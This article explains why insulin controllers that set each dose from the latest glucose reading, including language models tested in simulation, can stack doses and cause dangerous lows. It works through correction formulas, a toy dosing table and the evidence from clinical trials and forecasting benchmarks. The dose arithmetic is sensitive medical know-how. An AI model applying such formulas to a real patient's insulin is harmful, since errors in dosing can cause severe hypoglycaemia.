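# Insulin dosing by language models from the latest glucose reading: early gains and cumulative harm

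## Glucose control as a feedback problem

Insulin is the hormone that lowers the amount of glucose, a sugar, in the blood. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or none of it, so they or their carers must decide many times a day how much to give. Since 2025 several research groups have tested whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make that decision. Their work has shown that a controller that sets each dose from the latest glucose reading, without counting the insulin it has already given, can bring glucose down quickly and then push it dangerously low. Luo and Zhu (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Dynamic Treatment Planners?*, reported this pattern in a small language model. Instructing the model to reason step by step improved its short-term control, but its doses added up to an overdose.

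### Type 1 diabetes and its treatment

In a healthy person, the beta cells of the pancreas release insulin when glucose rises, and muscle and fat then draw glucose out of the blood. Another hormone, glucagon, raises glucose when it falls. Together the two hormones hold glucose at roughly 72 to 108 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), according to Khodaei, Candelino and colleagues (2019), in *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems*, a review of automated drug delivery. In type 1 diabetes the beta cells are gone, usually because the immune system has destroyed them. Without insulin the body turns to burning fat, which releases acids called ketones, and a build-up of ketones (ketoacidosis) can kill. Every patient with type 1 diabetes needs insulin from outside the body, according to MSD Manuals' *Medications for Diabetes Mellitus Treatment*.

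Treatment imitates the missing cells with two kinds of dose. Basal insulin is the continuous background supply the body needs even during sleep or fasting. A bolus is a single dose for a meal or a high reading. People who inject usually take long-acting insulin for the basal supply and rapid-acting insulin for boluses. An insulin pump commonly uses rapid-acting insulin for both, delivering the basal supply under the skin at a set number of units per hour.

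The size of a bolus for a high reading depends on the correction factor, which is how far one unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose in a given person. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DiabAgent*, write out the usual calculation:

correction dose = (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ correction factor

If someone has a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, a reading of 220 and a target of 120, the gap is 100 and the dose is 2 units. For a meal, the calculator divides the grams of carbohydrate by the number of grams that one unit covers for that person. It also accounts for insulin on board, the part of earlier doses that has yet to act.

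Both personal numbers are estimates, and they shift with exercise, illness and the time of day. Suppose exercise has raised the same person's true correction factor from 50 to 75. The same 2 units would then lower glucose by 150 instead of 100, leaving it at 70, on the edge of being too low. The formula also gives only the total fall, not its timing.

### Slow insulin, imperfect sensors

Most systems in this field take readings from a continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor under the skin that typically reports every five minutes. It measures glucose in the fluid between cells, and glucose takes time to pass into that fluid from the blood. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* gives a general range of 5 to 15 minutes for this delay, while *Myths and methodologies* reports an average of 5 to 6 minutes in healthy adults and about 2 minutes for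 some newer sensors.

The readings are noisy as well as late. *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* puts the expected average error at 10 to 12% of the reference value, or about 7 or 8 mg/dL when true glucose is 70. *A Comparison of the Interstitial and Blood Glucose Responses*, a trial that compared sensor and blood values after sugary drinks, found the sensor less accurate when glucose was falling and when it was low, which is when errors matter most. *Expanding the horizon of continuous glucose monitoring into the future* explains that during a fast fall, blood glucose can already be too low while the sensor still reads normal.

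Insulin acts far more slowly than the sensor. For the common rapid-acting insulins (aspart, lispro and glulisine), Khodaei and colleagues list an onset within 15 minutes, a peak at 30 to 90 minutes and a total duration of 3 to 5 hours. A later table, in *Biotechnology Revolution Shaping the Future of Diabetes Management*, gives a total duration of 2 to 4 hours for the same three. These insulins are rapid only compared with the older manufactured human insulins, which people had to inject half an hour before eating. *Impact of structure and formulation changes on the function of insulin products* describes how chemists changed a few of insulin's amino acids so that it would enter the blood sooner.

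Based on figures from Khodaei and colleagues, a controller that decides every 15 minutes makes two to six more decisions before a dose has its strongest effect, and 12 to 20 before the dose wears off. Even a perfect sensor with no lag would not change this.

Insulin cannot be removed once it has been delivered. Switching off a pump stops future delivery, but the insulin already under the skin keeps entering the blood. Khodaei and colleagues note that exercise can speed up this absorption and cause low blood glucose without any extra insulin, and that a system able to deliver only insulin cannot correct it. Treatment requires carbohydrate by mouth or glucagon. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* recommends a rapid-acting correction only when more than three hours have passed since the previous rapid-acting dose, so that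 doses do not accumulate.

Low glucose, or hypoglycaemia, is the more urgent of the two errors. The American Diabetes Association (2025) sorts it into three levels. Level 1 is from 54 up to 70 mg/dL, and level 2 is below 54. Level 3 is any low, whatever the reading, that alters a person's mental or physical state so much that someone else must help. A patient sheet from the American Diabetes Association (2025) lists effects from shakiness and a fast heartbeat to confusion, seizure and coma, all of which can happen in a single episode.

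Moderately high glucose does most of its harm over years, to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a large randomised trial in type 1 diabetes, tighter glucose control reduced the development and progression of this damage by 50 to 76%. The American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee (2024), in *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia*, cites that trial and sets goals that reflect the greater urgency of lows. Most adults should spend more than 70% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, with less than 25% above that range (six hours a day), less than 4% below 70 (about 58 minutes) and less than 1% below 54 (about 14 minutes). Withholding insulin is still unsafe as a default, because a prolonged lack of it leads to ketoacidosis.

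### The feedback loop

Engineers describe this kind of treatment as a feedback loop with four parts. A measurement shows the patient's state, and a controller compares it with a target and chooses an action. A device carries out the action, here by delivering insulin. The patient's body responds, and the next measurement reflects that response. Khodaei and colleagues stress that manual and automated treatment differ little at this level. A person who pricks a finger, works out a dose and injects it is the controller in such a loop. In an automated insulin delivery system, the controller is software that works with a glucose monitor and a pump.

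Feedback can correct for events the controller had no data on. If a person eats more than expected, the controller can respond to the rise in glucose readings. But the response arrives late. Khodaei and colleagues wrote in 2019 that very few controllers could hold glucose tightly without meal announcements, because insulin takes around 70 minutes to reach its peak action.

Much of the patient's state is also hidden from the controller. Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, treats insulin in the blood, absorption from the gut and glucose release from the liver as quantities that the controller must infer. Sarkar argues that a single reading is not enough to infer them because the sensor lags and insulin may take hours to absorb and clear.

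In one-off advice, someone describes a situation and receives an answer, and the exchange ends. *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* (Healey, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied questions of this type, in which the parent or carer of a child with type 1 diabetes gives a current reading between 250 and 400 mg/dL and asks what to do right now. The model never receives the child's later readings. Under repeated control, the model receives each new reading and its earlier doses have helped to produce that reading, so a small bias in one decision can return in all the decisions that follow.

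Most tests of medical language models cover one-off cases. Li and colleagues compared six earlier medical benchmarks with their own and found that all six score answers, records or plans for a single encounter or a supplied history. None includes a treatment whose effects come back to the model, so high scores are little evidence that a model can control glucose. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) similarly note in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* that Med-PaLM 2's score of 86.5% on a set of licensing-exam questions does not show that this medical language model can advise a particular patient on changing the dose of a particular drug. In practice, repeated advice can amount to control. If a parent asks a chatbot about a high reading every hour and follows the answers, the chatbot becomes part of a feedback loop in which each answer can affect later readings.

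### A language model as the controller

A language model only takes in and produces text, so an ordinary program has to send it the glucose readings and set the pump. In Luo and Zhu's simple setup, every 15 minutes the program wrote out the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin rates, with their times, as 16 lines of text. A standing instruction gave the goal (keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL) and asked for an insulin rate from 0 to 9 units per hour. The program set a simulated pump to that rate, a computer model of a patient moved forward 15 minutes, and the program wrote the next prompt. A full run covered 16 hours, or 64 decisions. The models came from two openly available families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, and had not been trained for the task.

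The permitted range was wide enough to allow harmful doses. At the top rate, each 15-minute step delivers 2.25 units of insulin, so eight steps, or two hours, would deliver 18 units. One of the simulated patients, a nine-year-old child, needs only about 17.5 units in a whole day.

A language model retains nothing between calls except what the program writes into the prompt, so the prompt serves as the controller's memory. Luo and Zhu's prompt included the doses from the past four hours, a period that covers most or all of the time rapid-acting insulin stays active. The model therefore had nearly everything it needed to estimate how much insulin had yet to act, but it had to make that estimate itself.

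Luo and Zhu also varied the instructions. One version added expert advice, including a warning that insulin acts with a delay. Another added a chain-of-thought prompt, which tells the model to reason step by step in writing before answering. The model had to analyse the patient's condition, then put its chosen rate between two markers so that the program could extract it. Only this number went to the pump, and nothing in the procedure checked that it followed from the reasoning.

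Later designs give the model more help. Sarkar's prompt is a short structured record with the current glucose (195 mg/dL in the printed example), a description of the trend ("rising rapidly"), the recent history and a precomputed value for insulin on board (2.5 units). Sarkar trained two small models to imitate an existing automated controller, and a separate layer of fixed rules checks each dose before the pump acts. Li and colleagues let the model operate the devices more freely. It can give a bolus, temporarily change the basal rate, request a finger-prick test or wait, and it chooses when to check again. In their main trials, the model made a scheduled decision every hour and up to six extra decisions a day when something unexpected happened, and it kept notes on how the patient had responded earlier.

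### Use, study and official advice

All three projects dosed simulated patients. Their authors are engineers and computer scientists who want controllers that can explain a dose or use a remark such as "I skipped lunch". Outside research, Healey and colleagues observe that patients and caregivers are already asking language models for advice about their medical data. Kishore and Navaneethan add that companies and clinics are already offering patients diabetes chatbots. They found no randomised evaluation of any such model in a diabetes workflow in the literature up to December 2025. Their search was selective and may have missed some, though a check of a trial registry in August 2026 found only one planned trial, which had not begun recruiting.

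Clinical writers have so far treated explaining glucose data and dosing insulin as separate tasks. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) compared a model's answers to questions about glucose-monitor data with clinicians' written answers. It supports using such systems to explain glucose patterns to patients, but leaves dose adjustment to clinicians.

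The UK's Diabetes Technology Network (DTN-UK) took a firmer position in January 2026. In *DTN-UK statement on Large Language Models*, Street accepts that general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Grok can help make a first estimate of the carbohydrate in a photographed meal or spot patterns in glucose data, but says they "cannot safely provide definitive medical advice or insulin dosing recommendations". The statement's nine policy points include a warning against relying on AI for critical, time-sensitive decisions, especially insulin adjustments, and another that chatbots fill in missing information to keep a conversation going, which can produce wrong answers that look confident. For insulin dosing, the missing information may well be the time and size of the last dose.

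Street, a committee member who writes as an "expert by experience", also seems to expect that people will ask anyway. The statement requires careful review of every change an AI suggests to doses, basal rates or pump settings. It concerns general chatbots and does not discuss purpose-built controllers with fixed dose limits, such as Sarkar's.

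## What a reactive policy is and why it overshoots

A policy is the rule, explicit or implied by behaviour, that turns the information a controller receives into an action. A bolus calculator's policy is programmed. A language model that receives a glucose record and returns a dose also has a policy, although nobody wrote it down, and a tester can map it by changing the record and noting how the dose changes. With insulin, it matters a great deal whether the dose depends on earlier doses.

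### Three ways to choose a dose

A reactive policy sets the dose from the latest glucose reading, or from the reading and its short trend, and gives little or no weight to doses that are still acting. In its simplest form it applies the correction formula afresh at every decision:

dose = share × (current glucose − target) ÷ correction factor

The share is the fraction of the calculated correction that the controller gives each time. If the correction is negative, the dose is zero. Suppose two people with the same correction factor both have a glucose reading of 200 mg/dL. One has had no rapid-acting insulin since yesterday, and the other took 3 units an hour ago. A reactive policy gives them the same dose.

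Another kind of policy first takes off the insulin on board (IOB), an estimate of the earlier insulin still to act:

dose = share × [(current glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − IOB]

Many insulin pumps already do this subtraction. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* describes a calculator that assumes a dose wears off in a straight line. If the user has set the duration of action to 4 hours and took 10 units 2 hours ago, the calculator counts 5 units as still on board and deducts them from any correction it suggests. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* gives a formula of the same form for automatic dosing and adds terms for unabsorbed carbohydrate and physical activity.

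The deduction is meant to prevent insulin stacking, which means giving more doses while earlier ones are still acting, so that their combined effect exceeds what the patient needed. Doses can overlap without stacking. A controller can give a small dose every hour, with four acting at once, and do no harm as long as the total is right.

Under a forecasting policy, the controller predicts how glucose will change after each possible dose and picks the dose with the best predicted course. Khodaei and colleagues describe the standard engineering version, model predictive control. The controller calculates the best sequence of doses for a window of time, gives only the first, and recalculates at the next reading. *Coming of age*, a review of the artificial pancreas, notes that this method handles slow insulin absorption more easily and accounts for boluses the patient has already had.

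Subtracting IOB is itself a crude forecast. The current reading minus the product of IOB and the correction factor is the level at which glucose will settle if nothing else affects it. A fuller forecast includes other effects, such as the rest of a meal reaching the blood. It also predicts the path as well as the end point, which matters because glucose can dip too low on the way to an acceptable level.

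A controller can fall between these policies. It could deduct half of the IOB or, as is plausible for a language model, deduct it on some occasions and not on others. The practical test is to hold the glucose readings fixed, change only the record of past insulin, and measure how much the dose changes.

### A toy example

This simplified example uses invented but plausible numbers. Glucose is 250 mg/dL, the target is 110 mg/dL, and the correction factor is 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin. (*Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use* cites UK guidance that one unit usually lowers glucose by 3 mmol/L, or 54 mg/dL, in adults with type 1 diabetes.) Each dose acts evenly over four hours and then stops, so one unit lowers glucose by 12.5 mg/dL an hour. There are no meals, the sensor is perfect, and basal insulin alone holds glucose level.

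Each hour, the controller gives half of the apparent correction. The reactive controller ignores IOB, while the counting controller subtracts it from the correction before halving. The last column of the table shows a reactive controller that gives only one fifth of the correction each hour.

| Hour | Reactive, half: glucose | Dose (units) | Counting, half: glucose | Dose (units) | Reactive, one fifth: glucose |
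|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 1.40 | 250 | 1.40 | 250 |
| 1 | 233 | 1.23 | 233 | 0.70 | 243 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.90 | 206 | 0.35 | 229 |
| 3 | 156 | 0.46 | 176 | 0.18 | 210 |
| 4 | 106 | 0 | 143 | 0.09 | 185 |
| 5 | 74 | 0 | 126 | 0.04 | 164 |
| 6 | 57 | 0 | 118 | 0.02 | 146 |
| 7 | 51 | 0 | 114 | 0.01 | 133 |

Glucose starts 140 mg/dL above target, so the patient needs 2.8 units in all. Both half-correction controllers first give 1.4 units. An hour later, glucose has fallen only to 233 mg/dL because three quarters of that dose has yet to act. The reactive controller responds to the remaining gap with another 1.2 units. This is still harmless, since the 2.6 units given so far would eventually bring glucose to 119 mg/dL.

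The mistake comes at hour 2, when glucose reads 200. Bringing it down to target takes 1.8 units, but 1.6 units are already on board. Less than 0.2 units more are needed, and the controller gives 0.9. At hour 3 the reading is 156, and the controller adds almost half a unit even though the insulin on board would take glucose to 74 without another dose.

At hour 4 the reactive controller has glucose at 106 mg/dL, within 4 mg/dL of the target, while the counting controller is still at 143. But 1.1 units of the reactive controller's insulin are still on board, enough to lower glucose by another 55 mg/dL, and the controller can't remove them. It gives no insulin from hour 4 on, yet glucose drops below 70 soon after hour 5 and ends at 51, a level 2 low. Stopping the trial at hour 4 would have led to choosing the wrong controller. Someone who looked only at the doses around the time of the low would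 also miss its cause, because the insulin was given before hour 4.

The counting controller avoids this because it bases each dose on the level at which glucose would settle, and closes half the distance between that level and the target. As an earlier dose acts, the reading falls and the IOB shrinks by a matching amount, so the settling level doesn't change until the next dose. The doses therefore halve each hour, and their total approaches 2.8 units without exceeding it. The reactive controller gives about 4.0 units.

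Cutting the share to one fifth nearly removes the overshoot, and glucose never falls below 109. But the controller is slower, and glucose is still 185 at hour 4, above the usual upper limit of 180. A designer who doesn't count earlier doses has to compromise between a fast controller that overshoots and a slow one that leaves glucose high for hours. Counting those doses removes most of this tradeoff. In the toy world, a controller that counts them could give the full 2.8 units at once and nothing afterwards, and glucose would run 250, 215, 180, 145, 110.

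No device in routine use measures insulin on board (IOB), the insulin still left to act. *Measuring the Mechanical Properties of Insulin* stresses that all current IOB figures are estimates, because the use and clearance of insulin vary between people and over time. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* allows for action lasting as long as 8 hours, compared with the 3 to 5 hours usually quoted for rapid-acting insulin. A dose also doesn't wear off at a constant rate. *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control* models it as insulin passing through two compartments in turn, which gives a slow start and a long tail. The paper warns that setting the duration too short raises the risk of low blood glucose, since the pump will count insulin as spent while it is still working.

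In the toy example, if the counting controller assumes that insulin lasts two hours when it really lasts four, it gives 3.4 units instead of 2.8, and glucose ends at 79. This overshoot is far smaller than the one from ignoring IOB altogether.

A reactive controller does more harm when its correction factor is wrong. Suppose exercise has raised the true correction factor to 75 mg/dL per unit while both controllers go on using 50. The counting controller leaves glucose at 86 mg/dL, while the reactive one sends it toward about 5 mg/dL, far below the level at which people lose consciousness. The counting controller stops early because the readings fall faster than expected while it is still deducting earlier doses, which the reactive controller does not do.

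### Faults that resemble reactivity

All three policies are feedback policies, and the counting controller responds to every new reading, so responding to readings is not itself the problem, despite what the word "reactive" may suggest.

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, the most common feedback method in industry, is reactive in some versions but not in others. As *Coming of age* explains, a PID controller for insulin adds up responses to the current distance from target, the accumulated distance over time, and the rate of change. None of these measures the insulin already given, so a plain PID controller can stack doses. *An Improved PID Algorithm* adds an estimate of insulin on board (IOB) to the controller, which still works by feedback but is no longer reactive in the sense used here.

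High gain is distinct from reactivity. Gain is the strength of the response to a given error, which in the toy example is the share divided by the correction factor. The timid controller has a low gain but is just as reactive as the bolder version, because it also ignores every earlier dose. A counting controller that gives the whole correction at once has a high gain and does not overshoot. Gain determines how much harm a reactive policy does. If the reactive controller gave the full apparent correction each hour, it would deliver 5.8 units by hour 2, more than double the requirement.

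A controller can also overdose with an exact figure for insulin on board if its objective covers too short a time. Suppose a forecasting controller has a perfect model of the toy patient, and its objective is to get glucose as close to 110 mg/dL as possible within one hour. One unit lowers glucose by only 12.5 mg/dL in that time, so the controller chooses 11.2 units. Over four hours, that dose would lower glucose by 560 mg/dL. The forecast is accurate, but the objective doesn't count the harm because it occurs after the first hour. With a window of four hours or more, the same controller would choose 2.8 units.

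A controller with no record of earlier insulin cannot account for it, so it gives the same doses as a reactive policy. The two problems need different fixes, however. The obvious remedy for a missing record is to supply it. In Luo and Zhu's experiment, the prompt listed four hours of insulin rates. A model that overdoses in that setting has failed to use information it had, and a fuller record would not obviously help. It can be impossible to tell the two cases apart from a single conversation. A parent who asks a chatbot about a reading of 300 could get the same full correction dose in either case.

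The definition has to mention the glucose trend because the trend can partly substitute for a missing dose record. In the toy example, a fall of 33 mg/dL between hours 1 and 2 is a clear sign that about 2.6 units are acting. In real life, glucose can fall for other reasons and, worse, may not fall even when insulin is acting. If 2.4 units are lowering glucose by 30 mg/dL an hour while a meal raises it by 30, the readings stay flat. A policy that follows the trend responds to the high, steady reading by adding insulin. When the meal stops raising glucose before the insulin stops lowering it, glucose drops with nothing to oppose the fall.

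*Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ren and Kouzel, 2022) describes the usual way around this problem. The control software estimates the patient's current status, including glucose and insulin on board (IOB), before it calculates the next insulin rate.

### When reactive dosing does harm

Many reactive policies are harmless. A person filling a bath by eye adjusts the tap according to the water level, without tracking how much water has already run in. This works because the level shows the tap's full effect almost at once. Reactive dosing becomes dangerous when four conditions all hold, and the toy example can be altered to show what each contributes.

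The overshoot occurs only if insulin's effect is delayed. If each dose took full effect before the next hourly reading, correcting half the remaining gap each time would bring glucose from 250 to 180, 145 and 128, approaching the target without passing it. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements* calls the delayed action of insulin infused under the skin the main difficulty for glucose control algorithms.

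Overshoot also requires doses to accumulate, which happens only when the controller acts again while earlier doses are still working. With the same slow insulin but only one decision every four hours, even a reactive controller that gives the full correction lands exactly on 110, because each dose is used up before the next decision. Some stock managers who reorder every week from a supplier that takes a month to deliver fail to count goods already on the way, just as a reactive controller ignores insulin that is still active.

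The hospital rule of waiting three hours between rapid-acting corrections makes a reactive policy safer without requiring anyone to estimate insulin on board (IOB). The consensus document that sets this rule extends the wait to more than four hours for regular human insulin, which acts for longer.

A further condition is that insulin can't be removed once it is given. If the toy controller could remove insulin as freely as it gives it, using the same half-correction rule when glucose is below target, glucose would still overshoot, but it would bottom out at 62 in hour 6 and be back at 103 by hour 9. Because insulin can only be added, glucose doesn't rise again until food, glucagon or the liver raises it. Cutting a pump's basal rate below what the patient needs has an effect similar to removing a little insulin, but the cut can't exceed the basal rate and acts as slowly as any other change.

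This one-sidedness limits even an ideal controller. Townsend, Seron and Magdelaine (2022), in *Optimal Responses to Constrained Bolus Inputs to Models of T1D*, proved such a limit for two simple mathematical models of glucose and insulin. They looked for the timing and duration of a single pulse of bolus insulin that would keep the glucose peak as low as possible without taking glucose below a fixed floor. In one of the solutions, glucose climbs to a peak, dips to the floor, and climbs again to a second peak of the same height. Changing the bolus to lower the peak further would then take glucose below the floor. The proof assumes complete knowledge of the disturbance and the body. A controller that ignores earlier doses reaches the limit sooner, and the latest reading doesn't show that it has.

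Finally, overshoot requires a gain that is too high for the delay. Whether a given share of the correction is safe depends on how many decisions are made while a dose is still active. In the toy example, with one decision an hour, giving one fifth of the correction each time is nearly harmless, but giving one half is not. If the controller gives half of the correction every 15 minutes, the interval in Luo and Zhu's simulation, it delivers 5.2 units before the one-hour reading. That is nearly twice what the patient needed in total, but the reading is still 208, so more insulin appears to be needed.

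More frequent readings can therefore make a reactive policy worse. According to *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring*, hospitals historically made little use of continuous monitors partly for fear of overlapping doses. A nurse who gets three to five finger-prick results a day has few chances to stack insulin, but a monitor that gives a new value every few minutes creates hundreds. The panel wants staff trained to respond to high-glucose alarms rather than to values they happen to notice, and to interpret trends rather than single readings.

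### Sliding-scale insulin

Hospitals have long used a reactive policy called a sliding scale, a table or formula that converts the current glucose reading into a dose of short-acting insulin, with nothing given below some threshold. On many wards, patients have received no insulin beyond these doses. *Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use* describes the scale as reactive to raised blood sugar. The review also notes that repeated one-off correction doses amount to a sliding scale, whatever staff call them.

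The main complaint against sliding-scale insulin in the clinical literature is that it leaves glucose too high, although the toy example might suggest a run of dangerous lows. A sliding scale gives no insulin at a normal reading, so it provides no basal supply, and it responds to a meal only after glucose has risen. The usual alternative is scheduled basal-bolus insulin.

The best-known comparisons of scheduled and sliding-scale insulin are the RABBIT 2 trials in patients with type 2 diabetes. The original trial had 130 participants on general medical wards. In a later trial in general surgery, *Randomized Study of Basal Bolus Insulin Therapy in the Inpatient Management*, Umpierrez, Smiley and colleagues (2011) assigned 104 patients to long-acting glargine once a day with rapid-acting glulisine before meals, and 107 to regular insulin by sliding scale four times a day. *Brazilian guidelines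 on prevention of cardiovascular disease in patients with diabetes* reports that scheduled insulin controlled glucose better in both trials, and that in the surgical trial it also reduced complications such as wound infection, pneumonia and kidney failure. The guideline discourages sliding scales in hospital.

These trials are good evidence against using a sliding scale as the whole treatment, but weaker evidence about the effect of ignoring IOB, because the groups differed in several ways. Patients on scheduled insulin received a faster insulin, doses timed to meals, and basal insulin regardless of their glucose reading. Any of these could explain their better glucose control.

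A later randomised trial, reported on a news page of the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2013), helps to separate them. It assigned 375 medical and surgical patients with type 2 diabetes to basal-bolus insulin, to a sliding scale alone, or to a daily basal dose with sliding-scale corrections. The basal dose with corrections controlled glucose about as well as full basal-bolus treatment. Sliding-scale dosing is thus tolerable as a minor addition to scheduled insulin, but it fails when used alone.

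*Real-world community hospital hyperglycemia management in noncritically ill, type 2 diabetic patients* compared basal-bolus insulin with correction doses alone and found a lower percentage of high-glucose days in the correction-only group. The paper argues that the RABBIT trials were small and had skilled research teams adjusting doses every day, which most hospitals lack. (It gives the surgical trial 375 participants, apparently confusing it with the later one.) That is a fair point about how well scheduled insulin works when busy staff manage it. But doctors chose the treatment and may well have reserved correction doses for patients whose glucose was easier to manage, so the finding is weak evidence for the sliding scale.

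*Sliding-scale Insulin Does Not Control Steroid-induced Hyperglycemia in a Non-diabetic Patient* (Regev and Regev, 2026) describes a case in which the scale does almost nothing. The patient was a 17-year-old without diabetes whose glucose had risen after a stem cell transplant because she was taking high-dose steroids and receiving all her nutrition, including a large supply of sugar, through a drip. Staff checked her glucose about every four hours and gave insulin by a formula with a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit. Regev and Regev reconstructed the formula from her chart and built a mathematical model of her glucose.

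Unlike in type 1 diabetes, her pancreas still worked. When injected insulin lowered her glucose, her own beta cells released less. In the model, an extra unit per hour of injected insulin leads the pancreas to cut its output by 0.7 units per hour, so the total rises by only 0.3. Her own insulin response settles in about 11.5 minutes, while injected insulin takes 64 minutes to peak. One injected unit therefore lowers her glucose by about 7 mg/dL at a reading of 150, whereas the ordered formula assumes 40.

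Regev and Regev write, "The scale is safe because it does nothing". Over nine simulated days, it delivered less than one unit of insulin a day and changed mean glucose by less than 1 mg/dL, or less than 1.5 mg/dL with a higher sugar supply. Staff had already tightened the correction factor from 60 to 45 and then to 40, with no visible effect.

Her chart also shows how easily a reactive policy can be credited with a fall in glucose it did not cause. One evening her glucose was 173 mg/dL, just under the night-time threshold, and she got no insulin. By about 4:15 the next morning it had fallen to 116. If a nurse had given her a unit at nine o'clock, the record would have shown a fall of 57 mg/dL after a dose.

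All of this depends on a model fitted to one patient, whose insulin sensitivity nobody measured. Regev and Regev extended the model to 4,995 virtual patients with working beta cells, and the ordered correction factor was far too weak in every one, by a median factor of 8.5. The result therefore depends less on her particular numbers, though the virtual patients share the model's structure. It does not directly apply to type 1 diabetes, where the body has no internal loop to offset the dose.

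Raising the gain causes trouble in the model because one unit lowers her glucose twice as much at 110 as at 190, so a correction factor strong enough to work at 190 is too strong at lower readings. Regev and Regev note that when the gain exceeds one, each correction overshoots its target, but the swings do not grow from one dose to the next. They would grow only if much of the earlier dose were still acting at the next check, and with four hours between checks, that growth would require a gain above 3.3. The long interval prevents the stacking seen in the toy example.

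Strong doses can still be unsafe because a single reading can mislead. The patient received a drug dissolved in sugar solution twice a day, which in the model raised her glucose for about an hour. With a correction factor of 5.8, if a check catches the morning peak of 186, the formula gives 10.5 units, and glucose then falls below 40. For a sustained reading of 190, it gives almost the same dose, 11 units, but glucose falls only to a safe 117. The formula cannot distinguish the two situations, and counting earlier insulin would not help here because the formula lacks information about the sugar. Regev and Regev propose replacing the scale with a continuous infusion, adjusted once a day based on the previous day's mean glucose, but nobody has yet tested this in patients.

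The simulations also show that charted glucose readings would reveal little of the danger. In the version of the model with steady insulin sensitivity, strengthening the correction factor from 40 to 2.9 reduced the lowest glucose over nine days from 124 to 63 mg/dL. The standard deviation of the recorded four-hourly readings rose only from 8.1 to 9.8. With checks every four hours, a dip that lasts half an hour has only about a one-in-eight chance of being recorded.

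## How closed-loop simulation exposes a reactive policy

In the toy example, the reactive controller and the counting controller both give a first dose of 1.4 units, so a tester who asked each for one dose at 250 mg/dL could not tell them apart. Their doses differ from hour 1, when there is an earlier dose to count, and the harm appears only after hour 5.

A test question reveals more if it mentions an earlier dose, because the answer shows whether the controller subtracts that dose, but the tester still invents the dose, its timing and the reading. When a controller runs for hours, the record fills with its own doses, and a controller that gives slightly too much insulin soon creates situations that nobody thought to ask about. Engineers distinguish open-loop tests, whose inputs stay the same whatever the controller does, from closed-loop tests, in which each action changes the next input.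 An open-loop test can catch a single reactive choice, but only a closed-loop test shows how a series of them affects the patient.

### Accurate forecasts, poor doses

Another way to test a model without a loop is to check how well it predicts glucose. Three studies of forecasting models (none of them chatbots) show that good predictions do not guarantee that a model has learned what insulin does.

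*Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues, 2024) compared two forecasters on ten simulated adults. One was a neural network trained on each patient's past data. The other, from the open-source insulin delivery system Loop, calculates the effects of food and insulin separately. On new data from the same routine treatment, the network predicted glucose half an hour ahead more accurately, with a typical error of 11.6 mg/dL compared with 18.5 for Loop.

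The team then used each forecaster to choose the mealtime doses. At every meal, the program drew 50 candidate doses at random, the forecaster predicted four hours of glucose for each, and the patient received the dose with the lowest predicted risk. Patients typically spent 86% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL with Loop's forecasts and 77% with the network's. They also had more lows with the network's forecasts.

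The network failed because bolus size nearly always matched meal size in its training data, which rarely included a large dose with little food. Four hours ahead, its error was about 23 mg/dL for familiar combinations of food and insulin and 63 mg/dL for unfamiliar ones, while Loop's was about 50 mg/dL for both. When Lee and colleagues gave a dose with no meal, the network tended to underestimate the fall in glucose or predict a rise.

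*From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests the same ability without a full controller. It first tests several types of forecaster on real records from three clinical trials. Some looked good overall, including one that caught 91% of approaching lows in a trial of 112 people. But in the hour after a bolus, when the most insulin is on board, that model caught only 18%. No model caught more than half of these post-bolus lows in any trial.

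They then retrained four types of model on simulated adults receiving standard automated treatment, and tested them on 20 adults the models had not seen. For each adult, they picked four moments and simulated the next two hours many times, changing only the insulin plan and keeping the patient, history, meals and random noise the same. They stopped, halved or raised the basal rate, or they removed, resized, moved or added a bolus. Each model had to predict the result of the new plan. In a separate task, the model had to pick the best of nine bolus sizes, from nothing to twice the patient's average.

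| Model | Right direction, basal change | Right direction, bolus change | Picked the best of nine doses | Average added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX (classical statistics) | 43% | 78% | 68% | 0.18 |
| GRU (neural network) | 2% | 14% | 31% | 0.47 |
| iTransformer (neural network) | 2% | 15% | 9% | 0.69 |
| Glimmer* (neural network) | 2% | 31% | 11% | 0.67 |

Picking at random would find the best of nine doses 11% of the time, so two of the networks did no better than chance. On basal changes, all three networks were wrong almost every time, so their errors were systematic. They had apparently learned to associate insulin with high glucose. Namazi and Shakeri suggest this happened because an automated controller gives insulin when glucose is high, so the two occur together in its records. A model can predict well from that association and still get the direction of a dose's effect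 wrong.

ARIMAX also tended to rank the insulin plans in slightly the wrong order, so its success with the nine doses may be partly due to which doses were included. The two-hour window is a more general weakness because it is shorter than the action of rapid-acting insulin. Lee and colleagues used four-hour forecasts for this reason.

The most extreme example comes from Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026). In two groups of 13 and 12 people with type 1 diabetes, *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* compared personal neural networks with a rule that predicts no change in glucose. The rule beat every network at one and two hours ahead, although it cannot represent any effect of treatment. In Namazi and Shakeri's tests on other data, the better networks beat the same rule, so the ranking depends on the set-up. But glucose changes slowly enough that a forecaster can be fairly accurate without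 accounting for insulin.

### How a simulator works

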